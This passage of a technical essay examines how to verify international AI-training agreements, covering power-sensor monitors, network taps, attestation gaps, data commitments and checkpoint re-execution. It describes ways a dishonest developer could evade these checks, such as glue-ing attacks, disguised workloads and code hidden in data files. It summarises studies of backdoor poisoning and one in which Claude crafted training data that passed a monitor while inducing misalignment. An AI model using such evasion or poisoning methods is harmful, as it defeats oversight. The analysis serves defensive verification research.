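The pattern of power use over time is more informative than the total. Training repeats the same cycle of calculation and communication at every step, and a sensor can detect this cycle. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that compute accounting will include classifying workloads by their power use, and researchers have now measured how well this works.

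*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) uses 930 honest and 680 deliberately disguised five-second recordings from an H200 GPU. According to Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), this study's classifier identified training with 97% accuracy on model families it hadn't encountered before. Detection fell to between 48% and 88% for one disguised form of light fine-tuning, but a further test that looked for each weight update raised it to at least 98%.

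A classifier of this sort has to learn what forbidden work looks like. Kimpson instead trained a monitor to recognize the declared work and raise an alarm at anything else. A sensor clamped around an H200's supply cable recorded 23.4 hours of current while the GPU trained a small language model, ran it or sat idle. The declared work was inference and idling, so the monitor learned only from those recordings. It checked the current every second and sounded an alarm when three out of five successive readings looked wrong.

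The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the training windows, including training under five kinds of disguise. It also detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, some of them only five seconds long, with a typical delay of three seconds. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work.

At one false alarm per 8.8 hours on each GPU, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. That rate is estimated from a single alarm, so the real number could be much lower or higher. The Verifier would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for groups of chips that set off alarms together. Hidden training on any serious scale should produce such groups.

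The monitor also depends on honest reference recordings of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of the recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time, which made the mistake obvious. But when the recordings contained some training, the monitor could miss hidden training while giving no alarms on permitted work. The Verifier can test for this by running known training and checking for an alarm, though in one of Kimpson's cases the monitor passed this test and still missed disguised training. The Verifier would therefore have to control the machine while making the recordings.

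More importantly, Kimpson tested whether a sensor can detect training among *inference*, whereas the example cluster's declared work is itself training. Telling one training run from another is a different and probably harder task. For now, the method looks most useful for checking the Prover's other chips, such as those it says are idle or serving users.

The Verifier also has to choose where to put the sensors. A few standard electricity meters could cover a whole data centre, but they would also measure the cooling, the network and the CPUs, which would add error. Measuring each GPU separately might require the Verifier to alter the servers' design and install thousands of devices. Baker and colleagues mention one sensor per rack as a cheaper compromise with larger errors.

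### Contributions that arrive as data

A developer can account for all of a cluster's chip time and still miss most of the compute behind a model. Chips elsewhere can contribute through files, which the cluster can load in almost no time. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues list hiding outside compute in supposed training data among the open problems, although they think it is probably solvable.

If a run starts from an imported checkpoint, meaning weights that another cluster has already trained, the certificate for day 1 should show this, because the chain of certificates then starts with a large file of unknown origin instead of random numbers.

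A checkpoint could also enter the cluster later, labelled as something else. The amount of traffic wouldn't reveal it, because a checkpoint can be much smaller than the training data. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 500 billion parameters takes up 1 terabyte, while 10 trillion tokens of training text take up about 40 terabytes at four bytes each. The Verifier therefore needs a record of what the traffic contains. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing network taps, devices that record passing data, on every cable between the cluster and the outside world. The taps would hash all the data going in and out, and an auditor could later demand the data behind any hash for checking at a secure facility.

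Cankaya and colleagues mainly want to stop results from getting *out* of the cluster. This also helps with the other gaps, because a secret training run inside the cluster is much less useful if the finished model can't leave without a record. Their proposal includes a gateway that removes signals hidden in message timing or headers, which hashes wouldn't cover. The proposal only deals with data sent over cables, so guards would still have to stop people from carrying disks out.

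**Text from a stronger model.** Training on another model's output is harder to detect because the text can look like any other training data. Suppose a model with 2 trillion parameters, all of them active, generates a trillion tokens to train a smaller model. This takes about $4\times10^{24}$ FLOP, not counting the compute that trained the larger model, and the text fits in 4 terabytes. The taps would record the text coming in, and the certificates would commit to it, but neither would show what produced it.

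The most useful evidence is a record of where the training data came from. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Prover account for a random sample of its data. For each item, the Prover could locate the passage in a large public dataset, name the company that supplied it, or produce the program that generated it. If a program generated it, a certificate from the cluster that ran the program would account for the missing FLOP. But public datasets and data from outside suppliers can contain text from undeclared models. Baker and colleagues consider accepting only public datasets above a certain age, but this would deprive honest developers of recent data.

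**Weight updates from another site.** Two data centres can train one model together by exchanging changes to its weights. An uncompressed change to every weight of the 500-billion-parameter model takes up 1 terabyte, so hourly exchanges would total more than 2,000 terabytes over 90 days, about 50 times the size of the training text. That much traffic would be easy to notice with a network tap. Compressed or less frequent exchanges would be harder to notice, and the Verifier would have to inspect the contents of the traffic.

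The checkpoints provide a second record. If work done on other chips contributed to the change in weights between two hourly checkpoints, the declared data and code wouldn't fully account for that change. But detecting this requires rerunning that hour of training.

### Two views of the prospects

Gloria Z lists completeness among the problems with "no settled design". To Gloria Z, verifying that declarations are complete seems extremely difficult, and resource accounting looks hard even for a data centre at a known location. Gloria Z sees the most promise in combining many imperfect signals, such as power readings, random challenges and spot checks, so that a dishonest operator would have to keep all of them consistent.

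Baker and colleagues are more optimistic. They found a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified, and they think states could eventually have six largely independent ways to verify compliance, so no single one would have to be perfect. But they expect that a Prover could get around the methods that rely on chips, taps and sensors until research on the open problems makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but their reliability is unclear. The power-meter study, which Baker co-wrote a year later, confirms that at least one of the sensors is weak when used alone.

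The two views disagree less than their tone suggests, because they concern different amounts of compute. Baker and colleagues aim to detect the use of thousands of chips over several months. At 40% of peak, 2,000 of the example's chips would do about $6\times10^{24}$ FLOP in 90 days. A system that found every hidden cluster of that size could still miss two racks running at full speed, which would be enough to exceed the treaty draft's limit.

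## What does a code measurement say about training data and objective?

A developer who has accounted for every chip still has to show what the chips were training the model to do. Attestation should help with this, because the hardware measures a server's software at launch and identifies it down to the last byte, but much of what shapes the model reaches the cluster later, as data, settings and grading programs.

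### From power-on to day 90

When a server in the example cluster starts up on the first morning, the measurements cover the GPUs' firmware and settings, along with the starting contents of the confidential virtual machine, including the kernel (the core of the operating system).

Once the operating system is running, servers commonly download a container, a package that holds the training script and the libraries it needs. The measurement covers the container only if the developer built it into the measured disk image or set up the boot software to hash it and add the hash to the record. Otherwise, the measurement identifies a machine that can run any container it receives.

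The program then starts reading its inputs and goes on reading them for 90 days. A launch measurement normally covers none of these:

| What arrives | When | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration files, command-line options and other settings | First minutes | Learning rate, mix of data, choice of loss function |
| Starting weights | First minutes, and after every crash | Everything the model already knows |
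| Data shards, the files into which developers split a dataset | Throughout | What the model learns |
| Reward models and grading programs | Start of reinforcement learning | Which behaviour the training favours |
| Reinforcement-learning environments, the tasks a model practises on | Throughout reinforcement learning | The same |
| New code | Whenever engineers fix or improve something | Anything |

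To install new code, engineers usually stop the job and restart it from the last checkpoint. If the container is part of the measured image, the restart produces a new measurement, which the Verifier has to recognise before accepting the next certificate. But most training programs are in Python, which can also load new code while it runs, without changing the launch measurement.

### What the WhatsApp auditors found

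Incomplete measurement can leave a system with severe security issues. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 issues in WhatsApp's private AI service, eight of them severe. Two of the severe issues involved unmeasured inputs.

One was a file of environment variables, the settings that the operating system passes to each program it starts. WhatsApp's system loaded this file after the measurement. A standard Linux variable called LD_PRELOAD makes a program load extra code before its own, so a malicious insider at Meta could have used it to copy every message to a secret server. A user's phone would still have received the correct hash when it checked the attestation.

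The other was a set of tables that the hypervisor uses to describe the machine's hardware to the operating system. An attacker could have added fake devices to the tables and described them as needing access to protected memory. The operating system would have granted that access, even though it was exactly the version Meta had published.

Trail of Bits also found that the phone relied on the firmware version in the attestation report, which compromised firmware can falsify. WhatsApp now checks the version in AMD's certificate for the chip, which the firmware can't alter. The firmware versions in a workload certificate would need the same check.

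Meta fixed all three problems before launch. It now verifies the hardware tables during boot, so tampering with them changes the measurement. Its fix for the environment variables is lighter and rejects only unusual characters and variables known to be dangerous. That makes sense for privacy, where the concern is that someone will inject foreign code. It wouldn't be enough for a training run, where ordinary values can matter just as much. A learning rate or dataset name contains no unusual characters, so a Verifier who cares about either needs a record of its value.

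The auditors' general advice is to measure all data a TEE loads or treat it as potentially hostile. A messaging service can treat inputs as hostile by limiting what they can affect. This is much harder in training, because the program is meant to let its inputs change the model.

### A known program with an unknown objective

Suppose the Verifier has read the training program line by line and the hash matches. The program may still leave the objective open. A typical one trains on several datasets at once and minimises a weighted sum of the errors:

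$$L(\theta) = \sum_k \lambda_k \, L_k(\theta;\, D_k)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $L_k$ is its error on dataset $D_k$, and $\lambda_k$ sets how much that dataset counts in training. The program reads the $\lambda$ values from a configuration file. If one of the datasets is used to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, setting its $\lambda$ to zero removes its effect on training, even though the program is unchanged and every data file is still present with the right hash.

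The data can also determine the objective. In one common kind of training, each example is a pair of answers with a label marking the one people preferred. If somebody swaps the labels, the same program trains the model to give the answers people rejected. A search of the dataset for forbidden text would give the same result before and after the swap.

A code measurement shows even less about reinforcement learning, because the scores for the model's answers come from a reward model or a grading program that the cluster loads later. An inspector who read the training program would learn that it maximises a score, but very little about how answers are scored.

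Data can also contain instructions for the computer. Trail of Bits' full audit report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists as a separate finding that the service stored its models as pickle files. Pickle is a Python format that can run commands when a program opens the file. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can trigger the execution of an attacker's code. They are concerned with outside attackers, but a Prover could use the same feature on its own cluster by keeping a harmless program in the measured image and putting its other code in files labelled as data.

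Formats that can hold only numbers and text close that route. A reviewer would also have to look for others, such as a setting that names a piece of code to import. In the extreme case, the measured program only downloads and runs a script, so its hash would be the same for every training run that used it.

### Recording what arrives later

The easiest remedy is to hash the configuration, which is only a few kilobytes. Settings come from several places and can override each other, so if the software hashed only the main configuration file, a command-line option could still change the learning rate without changing the hash. It is safer for the program to combine all the sources first and hash the final values just before training begins. If it commits to each value separately, the Prover can reveal the number format and the data mix while keeping the learning rate secret.

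A stronger remedy is to commit to a hash of every data shard as well. The example run's 40 terabytes of text would make 40,000 shards of one gigabyte each, and their hashes would fit in 1.3 megabytes. The program can check each shard against the list of hashes as it reads the data, and reject any shard that doesn't match.

The order of the data needs its own commitment. Chantasantitam and colleagues point out that reordering records can affect properties such as a model's fairness, but their multiset hash doesn't record the order in which the program requests them. Programs normally shuffle data using a random seed, a number that determines the sequence, so a commitment to the seed and the shuffling code fixes the order in a few bytes. A Prover who could choose the seed freely might try many on a small scale and keep the one it liked best. Hashing together a number from each side would produce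 a seed that neither could choose. The record also has to allow for honest exceptions, because developers sometimes skip a stretch of data that made the training unstable.

Neither remedy covers things that don't exist yet when the run begins, such as a reward model trained in the second month. For these, the software has to extend the measurement during the run. Gloria Z mentions the registers that make this possible, which Intel's TDX calls RTMRs. They work in the same way as the boot record, so software can add a hash to them but can't take one out. The procedure would be roughly this:

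1. The reviewed part of the program includes a loader, which is the only way for outside files to get in.
2. Before passing on a file, the loader hashes it, writes the hash in a log and adds it to the register.
3. When the Verifier sends a challenge, the chip signs the current value of the register.
4. The Verifier recalculates that value from the log. If anyone has deleted or altered an entry, the two values differ.

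A Prover who loaded an undeclared reward model on day 40 could not remove the evidence on day 41. But restarting a server clears its register, and in a cluster this size some server restarts almost every day, so the chain of certificates has to preserve the value from before each restart. The method also depends on step 1, because if the program has any other way to read files or receive network data, the register will not record what comes in that way.

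Replies from outside tools remain hard to verify. The loader could hash each web page that a model retrieved during reinforcement learning, but the page may have changed or disappeared by the time the Verifier checks whether the reply was genuine.

### Checking the data without seeing it

The Verifier can learn about the contents of the data by running an agreed test on it inside a TEE and receiving only the signed result. This is the strongest of the remedies, and researchers have tried it with one type of test, which measures how often a characteristic occurs in a dataset.

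*Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2023) was a response to draft laws that would require training data to be representative. A regulator might want to know that the share of women in a medical dataset is within a certain range, but the developer isn't free to hand over patients' records. Duddu and colleagues looked for ways to prove this without a TEE.

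The Verifier can check the share of women in the training data by examining the finished model. It trains many models of its own, some on data with the required share and others on data with a different share. It then trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart by the numbers in a model's first layer, and applies this classifier to the Prover's model. This method doesn't need access to the Prover's data, but it makes mistakes. In the cryptographic alternative, the Prover splits its data into two parts that each look random and sends them to two independent servers, which jointly compute the share and train the model again. Duddu and colleagues combine the two methods. In one version, they set the classifier to accept no more than 5% of models that break the rule, and a Prover whose model is rejected can appeal by using the cryptographic method.

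Neither method would work for frontier models. The Verifier can't train dozens of them for comparison, and cryptographic proofs are far too slow. Asokan says that proving a single training step takes about 15 minutes, a figure Chantasantitam and colleagues attribute to an experiment with VGG11, an old image classifier. At that rate, proving a run of a million steps would take over 28 years.

TEEs reduce the overhead of certification to a tolerable level. In Laminator, which runs small models inside Intel's SGX, certifying the distribution of a characteristic added between 0.36% and 2.05% to the running time, according to Asokan. PAL\*M, its successor for language models, did the same for a full collection of books. With the dataset in protected memory, the job took 339 minutes and certification added about 0.02%. With the dataset on disk, certification increased the time from 332 to 577 minutes,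 or by 74%. The paper reports this overhead as 42.5%, which is the added time as a share of the total.

The increase is so large because counting takes only about 3.8 milliseconds per record, not much longer than the hashing. But the Prover has to do this only once per dataset.

A certificate about a dataset is useful only if the model trained on that dataset, and the hashes in the dataset and training certificates often won't match. Before training, software converts the text into tokens and cuts it into pieces of equal length, which changes every hash. The two certificates may also use different kinds of hash, such as an ordinary hash for the published dataset and a multiset hash for training. PAL\*M issues extra certificates to connect them. One confirms that a certain program turned dataset A into dataset B, and another confirms that two kinds of hash belong to the same data. Producing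 the second took 3.65 milliseconds per record on each core. For 10 trillion tokens in records of 1,024, that would be about 9,900 core-hours, or about an hour on 10,000 cores.

How reliable a result is depends on the test. Searching for exact copies of listed documents is simple and reliable. Checking that virology makes up less than 1% of the text requires a program that recognises virology. If that program misses a fifth of the virology, text certified at 1% could contain 1.25%, or more if the developer has paraphrased passages to avoid recognition.

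Percentages can also be too coarse to reveal the harm a regulator is worried about. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that altering 0.1% of the pretraining data was enough to plant a hidden harmful behaviour in small language models, which otherwise acted normally. In the example run, 0.1% would be 10 billion tokens, and a table of the dataset's contents rounded to the nearest percent would probably look the same with or without them. If one document in a thousand is bad, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one bad document, but an inspector would still have to recognise it.

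### Code that the Verifier may not read

Everything so far assumes that someone on the Verifier's side has reviewed the measured program. That review is useless unless the reviewer can confirm that the compiled program the chip measures was built from the source code they read.

The usual way to connect a code measurement to source code is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. Builds often differ for harmless reasons, such as a compiler inserting the time of day. A reviewer whose hash doesn't match then can't tell a harmless difference from a hidden change. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's images weren't fully reproducible, and reported that full reproducibility remained difficult even for a company that wanted outsiders to check its work.

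A further problem is that a frontier developer's training code contains some of its most valuable secrets. Reviewers could read the source in a secure room at the developer's site, compile it on a machine that both sides trust, and leave with only the hash. Alternatively, a TEE could compile the source and sign a statement giving the hashes of the source and the program it produced. Meta's automated build system now does something similar by recording where each program came from.

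A public log of approved hashes would also help, because it would prevent the Prover from showing reviewers one version and quietly getting another approved elsewhere. In WhatsApp's case, the internet company Cloudflare keeps such a log. According to NCC Group (2025), another firm that audited the service, the log includes the system images and hashes of the prompts that the language model receives. Including the prompts was sensible, because they are text that changes what the program does.

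Review takes a lot of skilled labour. Trail of Bits recorded 12 weeks of effort on WhatsApp's system, and NCC Group's audit took 115 person-days, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks*. A training program may change every few days. If engineers installed 30 new versions during the example run, nobody could put that much work into reviewing each one.

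One response is to divide the program into two parts. The first would be small and rarely change. It would load files, hash them and write out checkpoints, and the reviewers would study it thoroughly. The second would be the developer's secret code, which would be connected to the outside only through the first part and could change as often as the engineers liked. This would be good evidence of which data entered and which model came out, but it would leave the objective unknown, since the secret code decides what to do with the data.

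### Proofs instead of reviewers

A mathematical proof that software has a certain property could replace some of this reading. Until recently, such proofs took too much work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. CompCert, a verified compiler, took about three person-years.

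The effort required has since fallen sharply. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the total in its title, and that total is 900 times the length of the seL4 proof. AI may write longer proofs than people do, so the work behind them may not be 900 times as great. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), and the work exposed hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed.

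Two features of the project suit a Verifier. Claude proved facts about compiled code, so a proof applies directly to the file whose hash appears in the measurement, and nobody has to reproduce the build. A computer checks the proofs, so it doesn't matter who wrote them. A Prover could write a proof about its own secret program and submit both to a checker inside a TEE, which would sign a statement that a program with a certain hash has the agreed property. Nobody seems to have tried this with training software, but every step looks feasible with current AI.

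The existing proofs are much narrower than a Verifier would want. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they show 239 test programs can't crash on inputs under 64 megabytes in a modelled RISC-V and Linux environment. RISC-V is a different processor design from those in NVIDIA's servers, and the test programs do one thing at a time, while a training run has thousands of chips working at once. A program that never crashes could also still train on forbidden data.

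So someone has to write down the right property to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that, as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and the assumptions behind it. For the loader, a suitable specification might be that no outside data can affect the weights unless the loader has hashed it first, which is precise enough to prove. I can't think of an equally precise way to specify that a training objective is harmless.

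### If the Verifier knew all the data

If the Verifier had the whole dataset in its original order, along with the code and every setting, it could settle almost any factual question about the data, and re-execution could confirm that the cluster used it. Many rules require no more than that. But regulators often care about data because they care about how the model will behave, and even complete knowledge of the data is a poor guide to that. In *GhostBusters*, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda describe generalisation from training data as an open problem.

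Several experiments from late 2026 show how wrong an inspector could be. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic team instructed Claude to write training data that would pass a monitor much like Anthropic's own but make a small research model misaligned, meaning that it would pursue harmful aims. Claude could practise against the monitor, and it succeeded with enough attempts.

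The team deliberately made the contest one-sided, and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences. But a Prover who has agreed to a particular test on its data, and has a copy of that test, is in the same position as Claude. The Verifier would do better to choose the test after the Prover has committed to the data. It should also limit how many datasets the Prover can submit, since the Prover can learn from each rejection.

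Other harm appears only when files are combined. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a bad dataset could have almost no effect until they added a clean one. In one experiment, a model trained on the bad data alone gave misaligned answers 7% of the time under certain instructions, about as often as before training. When four-fifths of the data was clean, the rate rose to 16%. The models were small and the datasets specially constructed, so the effect may be rare in practice. If it isn't, a Verifier can't approve shards one at a time and conclude that the whole is safe. Testing every pair among 40,000 shards would take about 800 million tests, and a harmful combination might involve three shards.

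The same applies to stages of training. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, studied a flaw that was planted during an early stage and initially appeared in at most 0.2% of attempts. After ordinary reinforcement learning, with nothing wrong in its data, reward or code, the flaw appeared in 40% to 98% of attempts on inputs like those in the training. An inspector could have correctly certified the second stage as clean even though the resulting model was flawed. AI auditors didn't help much, since fewer than one in 20 of their warnings was correct.

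Methods for inspecting training data may improve. Rosser and colleagues developed one that identified a trait hidden in a dataset, in a controlled test with both poisoned and clean data. For now, a claim about behaviour requires tests of the finished model, and its hash to show that it came from the run. Such tests can miss a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, like the one in Zhang's pretraining study. If the behaviour appears after release, the commitments will still exist, so investigators can demand the data behind them and look for the cause in the files the cluster actually used.

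## Can re-running parts of a training run confirm the claims?

A Prover's commitments fix its account of which code and data produced which checkpoints, but the account could still be false. A Verifier can test the account by loading one checkpoint on separate chips, training from it on the declared data for a few minutes, and comparing the result with the Prover's next checkpoint. If the two match, the account of that part of the run is probably true, even if the Prover has tampered with every chip in its own cluster.

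### From stolen models to treaties

The method began as a way to settle disputes over stolen models. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way for a model's owner to prove that it had done the training. The owner saves checkpoints and records which data went into each step, so a court can re-run any steps it chooses. A thief who has only the final weights would have to fabricate checkpoints leading to them. Jia and colleagues argued that working backwards from the weights to do this would take at least as much computation as training. Other researchers soon found ways to fake the checkpoints with less computation, and a 2022 follow-up is titled *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*.

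Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted the method to rules on AI training. The Prover keeps a training transcript containing the settings, the data in order and the checkpoints. A dishonest Prover is harder to catch than a thief, because it knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on a false one than the original run cost. Shavit left a provably secure protocol to future work.

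*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses the data part of the problem, which it calls proof-of-training-data. The declared training must lead to the declared checkpoints, and the Prover must not be able to find different data that would also lead to them. Re-running segments tests only the first requirement. Without further rules, a Prover could declare that its finished model was the random starting point and that no training had happened.

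A check would go roughly like this:

1. The Prover commits to the code, settings, data and starting weights before the run, and to each checkpoint as it saves it.
2. After the commitments are in, a random draw picks some segments, each running from one checkpoint to the next.
3. The Prover supplies the checkpoints and data for those segments, and the Verifier checks them against the commitments.
4. A cluster that both sides trust trains from the start of each segment to its end.
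5. The Verifier compares the new weights $\hat{W}_i$ with the declared weights $W_i$.

Choi and colleagues measure the difference relative to how far the weights moved during the segment:

$$\frac{\|\hat{W}_i - W_i\|}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|\hat{W}_i - W_{i-1}\| + \|W_i - W_{i-1}\|\right)} < \epsilon$$

The Verifier chooses the tolerance $\epsilon$ by repeating honest training several times and seeing how much the results vary.

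### How many segments to check

Suppose the example cluster saves a checkpoint every 13 minutes, which divides the 90 days into about 10,000 segments. If 1% of them are false, the chance that 300 random checks find at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

Those checks repeat 3% of the run, or about 650,000 GPU-hours. A trusted cluster of 300 similar chips could keep pace with the training if it worked as efficiently as the original cluster.

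The number of checks depends on the share of segments that are false, not the total number of segments, so shorter segments reduce the computation required for checking. With hourly checkpoints, the same 300 checks would repeat 14% of the run. But shorter segments require more storage. Re-running a segment requires the optimiser's state as well as the weights. For a model with 500 billion parameters and a typical optimiser, these take up about 6 terabytes per checkpoint, so storing all 10,000 checkpoints would take 60 petabytes.

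*SciCheck* (2026), a system for verifying machine-learning research, reduces the storage by drawing segments during the run. At the end of each pass through the data, the researcher commits to that pass's checkpoints. A random number generated after the commitment determines which segments are drawn, and the researcher deletes the others. If the example cluster did this daily, it would hold about 670 terabytes of undrawn checkpoints at a time. But a Verifier who became suspicious a year later would find most of the evidence gone.

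Random checks are very poor at finding a single false segment. If only one of the 10,000 segments is false, re-running 300 at random has a 3% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance would require re-running 9,500.

One false segment is enough to hide most of a forbidden run. Suppose a Prover trains a model on banned data for 60 days and then on permitted data for 30. It also trains a second model for 60 days, using only permitted data. It then presents the second model's checkpoints followed by those from the first model's last 30 days, as if they came from one run. Every segment reproduces correctly except the one where the two runs join. Choi and colleagues call this a glue-ing attack. To catch it, the Verifier needs a test that takes little enough compute to run on every segment.

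### The cheap tests

Choi and colleagues tried several such tests on GPT-2, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The simplest test measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints. Two separately trained models have very different weights, so splicing checkpoints from one run onto another causes a sudden jump.

Their more original test uses the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just read. They measure its memory of a piece of text $d$ as

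$$\mathcal{M}(d, W) = \text{average loss on unseen text} - \text{loss on } d$$

where the loss is the model's prediction error. This number peaks at the checkpoint right after the model trains on $d$, then slowly declines. If the declared data for a segment shows no such peak, the model probably didn't train on it. The test only requires running the model forwards on a small sample of the data.

| What the Prover does | What the tests showed |
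|---|---|
| Glues two runs together | The weights jump at the join, and the later checkpoints show no memory of data from before it |
| Invents checkpoints in between to smooth the jump | The usual peaks in memory are missing, even in a 1% sample of the data |
| Skips some of the declared data | A version of the memory test could tell a segment with 5% skipped from an honest one |
| Trains on extra, undeclared data | The memory test shows nothing, but the weights move unusually far and re-running the segment gives a different result |

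With a 1% sample, the new tests use about 1.3% as much compute as the training, or 280,000 GPU-hours for the example run. They complement random re-runs well because they can detect a single join and identify suspicious segments for the Verifier to re-run.

The method's main weakness is still data that the Prover adds without declaring it. The Verifier can't test whether the model has memorized text that the Verifier doesn't know about. If the Prover adds data throughout the run, random re-runs should find it, and if it adds a lot to a few segments, the weights will move too far. Both tests miss a modest amount added to a few segments. Choi and colleagues say their method therefore can't yet detect an inserted backdoor or a copyright violation. The Prover might also hide a large change in the weights by temporarily using a lower learning rate than it declared.

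The memory effect was clearer in a model with a billion parameters than in smaller ones, which is encouraging for frontier models. However, the effect seems to weaken near the end of training, when the learning rate shrinks.

### False transcripts that reproduce correctly

A cleverer Prover can make a transcript in which every segment reproduces when re-run. It could create training examples that push the weights towards a model it has already trained elsewhere. A re-run would confirm each step because the examples do have that effect.

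Choi and colleagues block this by calculating the random seed from a hash of the whole dataset. To craft a useful example, the Prover has to know what the weights will be when the model trains on it. But changing one character in any example changes the seed, which changes both the starting weights and the order of the data.

The training program can also be dishonest. Baker and colleagues describe code that ignores the training calculation and overwrites the weights with precomputed values hidden in the data. They would require the program to have the structure of ordinary training:

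$$W_{i+1} = W_i + u(g_1, \dots, g_i), \qquad g_i = \nabla_W L\big(f_{W_i}(X_i)\big)$$

Here $X_i$ is a batch of data, $g_i$ is the gradient (the direction in which that batch pushes the weights), and $u$ is a short formula that turns gradients into an update. The Verifier would run each function in isolation and recalculate the gradient with software it trusts. The update formula would then receive only gradients, so it could not access weights hidden in the data. The Prover could still put something strange in the model $f$ or the loss $L$, so reviewers would concentrate on those.

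Baker and colleagues warn that all these defences are heuristic and that nobody knows which combination would be enough. Shavit suggests that the Verifier could keep some of its tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does.

### Results that don't quite match

Running the same training program twice usually gives slightly different weights, even when nobody cheats. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, if you start with 100 million, adding 1 and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but subtracting 100 million and then adding 1 gives 1. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in whatever order its circuits finish, and the rounding differences grow from one training step to the next.

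A Verifier can allow for this with a tolerance. In the GPT-2 experiments, the variation between honest repeats was small compared with the effect of adding data. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients instead of weights and sets its tolerance from experiments. But any tolerance leaves room for small changes, and Choi and colleagues point out that a small change to the weights might be enough to insert a backdoor.

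The alternative is to make the training exactly repeatable. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) reported that this slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s by 1.6% to 8.2%. Larger runs often split individual layers between GPUs, and the repeatable settings for the resulting traffic reduce bandwidth by 64% to 89%. The paper proposes writing new software to avoid this loss.

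Repeatability also makes disputes easier to settle. *Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism* describes a way to make a trainer's and an auditor's GPUs produce the same results from the same computation, so that the two parties can use binary search to find the first step where their results differ. If a segment has 100 steps, they compare weights at the halfway point, then halfway through the half where the results diverge, and so on. About seven comparisons are enough to find the disputed step. *Verde* (2025) uses a similar idea to let a referee with very little computing power decide which of two providers is wrong.

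Even with exact matching, the Verifier has to distinguish a faulty chip from a dishonest Prover. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list this problem as open.

### Data that doesn't exist yet

In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its training data during the run, so nobody can hash the dataset beforehand to fix its order. Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, and Shavit saw no obvious way to extend advance commitments to cover it. This gap matters more than it did in 2023, because reinforcement learning now makes up much more of a frontier model's training.

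Re-execution can still cover part of the process. The model's attempted answers come from a known checkpoint, so the Prover could save the random seeds and the trusted cluster could regenerate a sample of the answers before re-running the updates. Baker and colleagues propose re-running samples of inference in this way and think the randomness of inference can be controlled with little overhead. They also suggest checking that the Prover didn't generate the data in a way that suits an attack. The cluster can't regenerate replies from outside tools, however.

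### A data centre that both sides trust

Re-running a segment exposes the weights, data and code, so the Prover won't do it on the Verifier's ordinary computers, and the Verifier gains little from a re-run on the Prover's computers. Shavit proposes using a small cluster that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world and enough computing power to repeat some of the training. Harack and colleagues would use the same kind of neutral data centre to test committed data.

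Baker and colleagues divide the job of securing the equipment used for re-runs between the two sides. The Verifier supplies, guards and operates the chips because it fears false results, while the Prover, which fears theft, controls everything that leaves. Someone the Prover trusts manages an outer room around the equipment, where they can block cables and radio signals, search people on their way out and watch the operators' screens. Only a result such as "300 segments matched" has to leave, and it reveals almost nothing about the model.

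Cankaya wants to minimize the equipment each side has to trust. Ordinary AI hardware would do the heavy computing, while small, simple devices would hash the data, compare the results and control what data leaves. Several different machines would repeat the same calculation, so one compromised machine couldn't determine the outcome.

The cluster has to resemble the Prover's closely enough to reproduce its results, which could be difficult if the Prover uses chips it designed itself. To reduce the hardware needed, Choi and colleagues suggest that the Prover re-run a suspicious segment on its own cluster and save many more checkpoints. The Verifier would then pick from the much shorter segments between those checkpoints. The two sides could repeat this until the remaining segment was small enough for the Verifier to run.

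Cost could decide whether governments agree to re-running. Shavit expects the costs of storage and re-execution to grow in proportion to the Prover's computing, and thinks developers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that partial re-running could verify practically every property of a training run, including the model's architecture, settings and data.

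### Proofs instead of a trusted cluster

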